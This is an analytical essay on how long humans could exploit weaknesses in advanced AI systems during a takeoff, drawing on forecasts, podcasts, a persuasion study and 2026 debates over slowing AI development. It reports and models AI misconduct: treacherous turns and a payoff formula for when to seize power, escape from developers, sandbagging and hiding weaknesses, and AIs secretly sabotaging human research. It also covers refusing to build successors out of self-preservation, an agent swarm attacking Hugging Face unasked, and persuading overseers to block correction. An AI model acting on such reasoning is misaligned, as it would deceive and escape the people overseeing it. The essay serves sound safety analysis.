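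A company can add AI researchers far faster than the chip industry could add human ones. Rising research difficulty slows progress only if it outpaces growth in the number of researchers, and the odds of that were about even in Tadepalli's simulations.

The other reply is that a takeoff could be short without an explosion. Lifland gave a 60% chance of a takeoff shorter than three years when his group's model predicted that doublings driven by research taste would probably get slower. Because the gap to superintelligence is finite, AI could close it even at a slowing pace if it started fast enough. Thorstad's objection is therefore much stronger against forecasts of a few weeks or months than against forecasts of a few years.

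## How long humans could use a weakness, and what for

A takeoff lasting a few years would not give people a few years to use any particular weakness. They would first have to find it and prepare to use it, and the developer might repair it in the meantime. The window for a weakness opens when people have found it and can act on it. It closes when somebody repairs it or when a successor without it takes over the system's work. In months, counting from the system's release, the window lasts

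$$W = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(R, S) - (D + P)\bigr)$$

where *D* is the date of discovery, *P* is the time people need to prepare, *R* is the date of repair and *S* is the date when the successor arrives.

Suppose an AI stops its current task when it reads a certain kind of contradictory instruction. Researchers discover this in month 4, then spend three months finding an instruction that works every time and setting up a way to send it. If nobody repairs the flaw and a successor without it arrives in month 10, people can use it for three months. If the successor arrives in month 7, they can't use it at all.

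| Successor arrives | Time people know about the flaw | Time they can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Month 7 | 3 months | none |
| Month 8 | 4 months | 1 month |
| Month 10 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Month 13 | 9 months | 6 months |

Delaying the successor from month 10 to month 13 extends the system's working life by 30% but doubles the window for using the flaw, from three months to six. Finishing preparation three months sooner would also double it. Developers who had implanted the flaw could prepare before the release and would have all ten months to use it.

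In practice, people may still be able to use a weakness after the developer repairs it. A company may keep selling the old system, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that outsiders have downloaded. The repair may also stop only the known attack, as happened with KataGo. People would then have to find a variation, though they could probably reuse much of their preparation.

If an AI has several weaknesses, the periods when people can use them may overlap. Suppose people can use one from month 7 to month 10, another from month 9 to month 13 and a third from month 12 to month 18. They would then have at least one available for 11 months in a row, though none lasts longer than six. This requires the weaknesses to close at different times. If a successor without any of them arrived in month 10, the first two periods would overlap for one month, and then people would have no weakness left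 to use. The weaknesses also have to serve the same purpose, since knowing how to make an AI overpay for supplies doesn't help people switch it off.

Humans could have less or more time to use a weakness than the interval from AGI to superintelligence, which forecasters put at anything from months to decades. If the interval were two years and a new model without the old one's flaws arrived every six months, people who needed seven months to find and prepare for each flaw would never get to use one. An AI's dependence on humans, however, could outlast the arrival of superintelligence. In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, but the AI waits until 2030 to kill nearly everyone because it wants to be sure it can survive without human labour. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, discusses this delay in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety podcast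 AXRP, and puts the point of no return at the end of 2027. The AI still needs human workers for two more years after that, but people can no longer use that need against it.

### What people could do with the time

The most obvious use of a weakness is to stop or correct a system that misbehaves, but the people who could do this may choose not to. In *AI 2027*, a company notices signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind. The committee slows down a little in one ending and carries on in the other, which leads to disaster. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors also tried to write an ending in which people took more than two or three months to make AI safe, but they couldn't make the politics realistic.

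People could also bargain with a system while it still needs their labour. In the AXRP interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib, a law professor, discusses letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who unreasonably interferes with either. He has in mind AGIs whose goals differ somewhat from people's but aren't the exact opposite, which leaves room for trade. How such systems treat people may also depend on how people treat them.

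The system may have little reason to keep its promises once it no longer needs people. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, relays a reply from another guest, Guive Assadi, that if there are many AIs and each expects better ones to follow, an AI that robbed obsolete humans would encourage its own successors to rob it. Lifland isn't convinced, because intelligence has limits and a fast takeoff might let a small group decide the whole future at one moment. People would therefore do better with bargains in which the system delivers immediately, such as a week of research for a week of computing time, than with promises about the distant future.

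Safety research may be the best thing to ask for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive of Anthropic calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because using that year's models to learn about dangerous agents would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can act as agents and deceive people, so researchers can study these problems directly and also use the models as research assistants.

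Findings about a system with serious gaps may not apply to a successor without them. A system with its own goals might also do poor safety research on purpose, and people would have trouble noticing because they would have no known correct answers to check it against. Even honest research carries a risk, because an AI that worked out how to give a more capable system whatever goals its builder chose could use the method to pass on its own goals.

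More time wouldn't guarantee success either. Lifland has sketched a simple model in which the chance of making an AI safe depends on how much computing power a company uses for safety, compared with what it would use at full speed, and on how good its leaders' decisions are. He doubts that a more detailed version would help much until someone can predict what goals a given kind of training produces.

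Finally, people can learn from failures that a more capable system would have avoided or hidden. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei cites the attack as one of two reasons he now wants AI development to slow down. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with similar goals and greater abilities could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

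A company that learns from visible failures may fix only those. Suppose a system has ten dangerous habits, and seven show up in testing. Once the company fixes those seven, the tests find no more problems. People would then have good reason to trust the system more, but they would be mistaken because it would still have the other three habits.

### What a system might do if it expects to be surpassed

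A capable system might affect how long humans can exploit its weaknesses, even if it has no feelings. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024), Peter Salib writes about what AI systems "fear" and "want", but says his argument only needs them to act as if they had fears and wants.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* introduced the best-known worry of this kind, the "treacherous turn". A weak AI whose goals conflict with human goals behaves well because people would otherwise shut it down or change it. When it is strong enough to win, it turns on them without warning. But an AI has a reason to wait only if it expects to become strong itself or to have a successor that shares its goals. An AI about to be replaced by a successor with different goals may never have a better chance to act than it has now.

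We can put this as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt to seize power succeeds now, *q* the chance that it succeeds later, and *s* the chance that the AI, or a successor with its goals, is still there to try. Count winning as 1 and a failed attempt as 0, and let *r* be what the AI gets if a successor with other goals replaces it peacefully. It does better to act early if

$$p > s\,q + (1-s)\,r$$

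With a 10% chance of success now and 90% later, the choice depends on what happens in between:

| The AI's situation | *s* | *r* | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will probably last, or its successor may share its goals | 50% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| It will almost certainly lose its place | 5% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| It will almost certainly lose its place, but people will honour a deal with it | 5% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.235 |

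These numbers are invented, but they show how rapid replacement could lead an AI to attack while it still has gaps. That attack would have a nine in ten chance of failing and giving people a warning, and a one in ten chance of causing disaster. The numbers also show how a modest deal could make the AI prefer to do nothing, if it believed people would keep their side.

An AI that acts early could try to escape from its developer rather than attack anyone. Lifland thinks staying will usually serve it better. The leading companies own most of the chips, so an escaped copy would improve more slowly than the AIs still inside, and the more computers it took over, the more likely someone would be to notice. An AI that stays can influence its successor's design and gain power as executives and officials come to rely on its advice. He thinks the best argument for escaping applies to an AI that can't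 pass its goals on to its successor, because staying would also mean losing. Competition between companies could make escape less attractive, since rivals' AIs could help search for an escaped AI. But if those AIs could prove it was untrustworthy, it might have to escape.

A system might instead hide its gaps. It would have to know about them, which is difficult. KataGo, for example, rated its position as nearly won until its stones were almost lost. The system would also have to expect people to exploit the gap, because if they would only repair it, the system would gain by reporting it.

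Hiding an ability is a different problem, and may be a bigger one, for anyone who hopes to use a weakness. In *AI 2027*, the AI deliberately works below its best on capabilities research to gain time to give its successor the right goals. From outside, this looks like a gap. People who built a plan around it would lose their advantage whenever the system chose to do better.

### Why an AI might refuse to build its successor

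A system that can't trust its successor might refuse to build one. Salib argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would refuse, at least for a time, because a more capable AI threatens its predecessor for the same reasons it threatens people.

His example is an AI that earns rewards for making paper clips. Because it happened to make them by bending metal, it comes to value bending metal. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting is quicker, comes to value casting, and competes with its creator for steel. The creator couldn't control what its successor learned from the rewards. It also can't copy its real goals across, because it can't read them in its own billions of parameters. Making an exact copy of itself would avoid this problem only if its goal didn't refer to itself. If the AI values the metal that *it* bends, it would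 still compete with its copy.

What an AI does therefore depends on when it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from an improved version, and aligning that version, which means giving it the goals the AI wants. Salib goes through all six orders:

| Order of arrival | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Refuses to improve itself until it can align the result |
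| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it has both of the missing abilities |
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align the result |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without stopping |
| Alignment first (two orders) | Improves as soon as it is able to |

He thinks the order in the top row is by far the most likely. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicted that progress would level off at roughly human level "at least if the AIs have any say". People and AIs would then be stuck on the same problem with about the same ability, and humans could use many of the weaknesses for far longer.

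The ranking by difficulty assumes that AI gains abilities roughly in the order people find them easy, but the unevenness of AI abilities is a good reason to doubt that. Salib acknowledges that there may be no single scale of intelligence, but thinks the steady improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 counts against this. A system could be excellent at machine-learning engineering but poor at reasoning about its own future. It would then start improving itself before it saw any danger. Salib replies that a system must understand its own goals to improve itself deliberately. But an AI following a company's instructions only needs to understand the company's goals, and Salib accepts that people could use systems with little self-awareness to improve AI.

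This is closer to what has happened. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation. Nothing suggests that today's models are holding back to protect their goals. Salib was writing about more coherent agents, so this doesn't refute him, but his plateau can't begin until such agents exist and can refuse to work. A company could retrain one that refused, or give the job to another model.

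Refusing to build a successor also fails to protect an AI if someone else builds one. Salib thinks AIs might prevent this together, since the first few able to improve themselves could easily coordinate and might be able to read one another's code. He even suggests they could secretly delay human researchers by corrupting data and adding bugs. That might give people more time, but they would be unlikely to consider a system safe if it had sabotaged their research.

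Others expect an AI to trust its successor more readily. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Lifland agrees that if alignment is hard for people, it is probably somewhat hard for AI, but he thinks the AI in his scenario could put at least a thousand times as much skilled thought into the problem as human researchers could. It might also be easier to pass on goals that training has already produced once than to instil different ones.

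### Dangerous gaps

Some weaknesses make a system more dangerous, so it matters which ones people try to preserve. Morris and colleagues describe a "Golem Problem", named after the clay giant of Jewish legend, in which a system has superhuman technical skill but little common sense. If told to reduce a hospital's waiting list, such a system might cancel everyone's appointments. Morris and colleagues think this combination could increase both accidents and misuse.

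The same unevenness could also make a system safer by keeping it dependent on people, and Morris and colleagues call for research on how jaggedness relates to real risks. The risk probably depends heavily on which ability is missing. Being unable to plan a year ahead limits the harm a system can do on purpose. But a system that can't foresee the effects of its actions may do harm by accident, even if it has every other ability. Giving it that foresight would be worth losing any leverage the gap gave people.

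Another problem with gullibility is that anyone can exploit it. If safety researchers can persuade a system to abandon a dangerous plan, a criminal may be able to persuade it to adopt one.

### People have weaknesses too

While people look for weaknesses in an AI, it may be able to exploit theirs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Most conversations lasted about 15 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

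The human persuaders were skilled and had strong incentives to try hard. The best laypeople had qualified through a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and the debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

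| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

None of the 275 human persuaders in these two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who started out opposed to the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. In a later experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

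Hackenburg and colleagues also tested why the AI won. The debaters wrote replies averaging 54 words and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

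The AI mostly won by supplying more information than a person can type, not by using a trick that works on everybody, which would be more alarming. The experiments didn't test whether it could persuade an engineer to give up a shutdown switch, which is much harder than shifting a stranger's opinion of a policy. Limiting the length and speed of its messages might remove some of the advantage, though the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

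If five people have to agree before anyone can use a weakness in an AI system, the system can stop them by persuading just one. It also has longer to exploit people's gullibility than they have to exploit its own, because developers can replace a gullible AI with a better one within months but have no comparable way to make people harder to persuade.

### Whether slowing down would lengthen the window

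The simplest way to get more time is to delay the successor. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. In September, Amodei proposed three steps without asking companies to halt training: independent evaluators with an employee's access to each company, common safety standards and limits on progress among companies in democracies, and coordination between governments worldwide. He said that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well.

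If only the successor in the example above were delayed by a year, from month 10 to month 22, the window would grow from three months to 15. In practice, a year-long slowdown might delay it by much less. According to Genewein and colleagues, hardware gets about 1.5 times better for its price each year, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms triple what the same hardware can do. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year. If a slowdown froze algorithms for a year while companies kept buying chips, effective computing power would still grow 3.75-fold. Companies could make up the missing factor of three in about five and a half months at the normal pace, so the freeze would delay the successor by about that long. Limiting chips as well would delay it for longer.

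What companies slow down also matters. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on computing power or automated research from rules that make companies hold back finished models for testing. A release delay keeps the current public model and its flaws in use for longer. But the company already has the successor and may be using it for research, while outsiders cannot search it for weaknesses.

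A slowdown can even shorten a window. Its purpose is to make AI safer, and a company that moves engineers to safety will probably repair flaws sooner. If the company repaired the example's flaw in month 8, people could use that flaw for only one month, no matter how late the successor arrived. The early repair would be a good trade if the flaw were a Golem-like gap, but a poor one if it were the only reliable way to stop the system.

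Most heads of rival companies welcomed Amodei's essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators too, and Elon Musk said "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details need work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the evaluators but didn't want a handful of organisations to control AI, and that the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives.

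Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. His objection matters in practice for anyone counting on a longer window, because a company that sets its own pace can also change it.

The two governments that matter most, the US and China, were hostile to a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected one on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

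Competition with China may be less of an obstacle than Trump's answer implies. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. When American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy. On this estimate, limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. A complete halt would be riskier, since a year-long one would outlast the present lead, though not the 13 to 14 months by which China would trail if it could copy nothing.

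Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on November 30 Amodei postponed the main training run of the company's next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen safeguards. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the delay. If the successor in the example were delayed by the full six weeks, the window would grow from three months to four and a half. If a rival's system without the flaw took over the same work in month 11, the window would grow to only four months. One company can therefore lengthen a window only until its customers switch to another company's system.

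Amodei now says that only legislation can ensure that all companies comply. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists the five principles Amodei wants it to include, one of which is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Of the five, this may matter most for how long humans could use a weakness, because self-improving AI could replace each model before people found a weakness to use.

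A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is an average over a lot of text, so regulators could use it to notice a sudden jump in general ability, but not to identify which gaps had closed. A company could stay within a limit on perplexity and still remove the one weakness that people were relying on.
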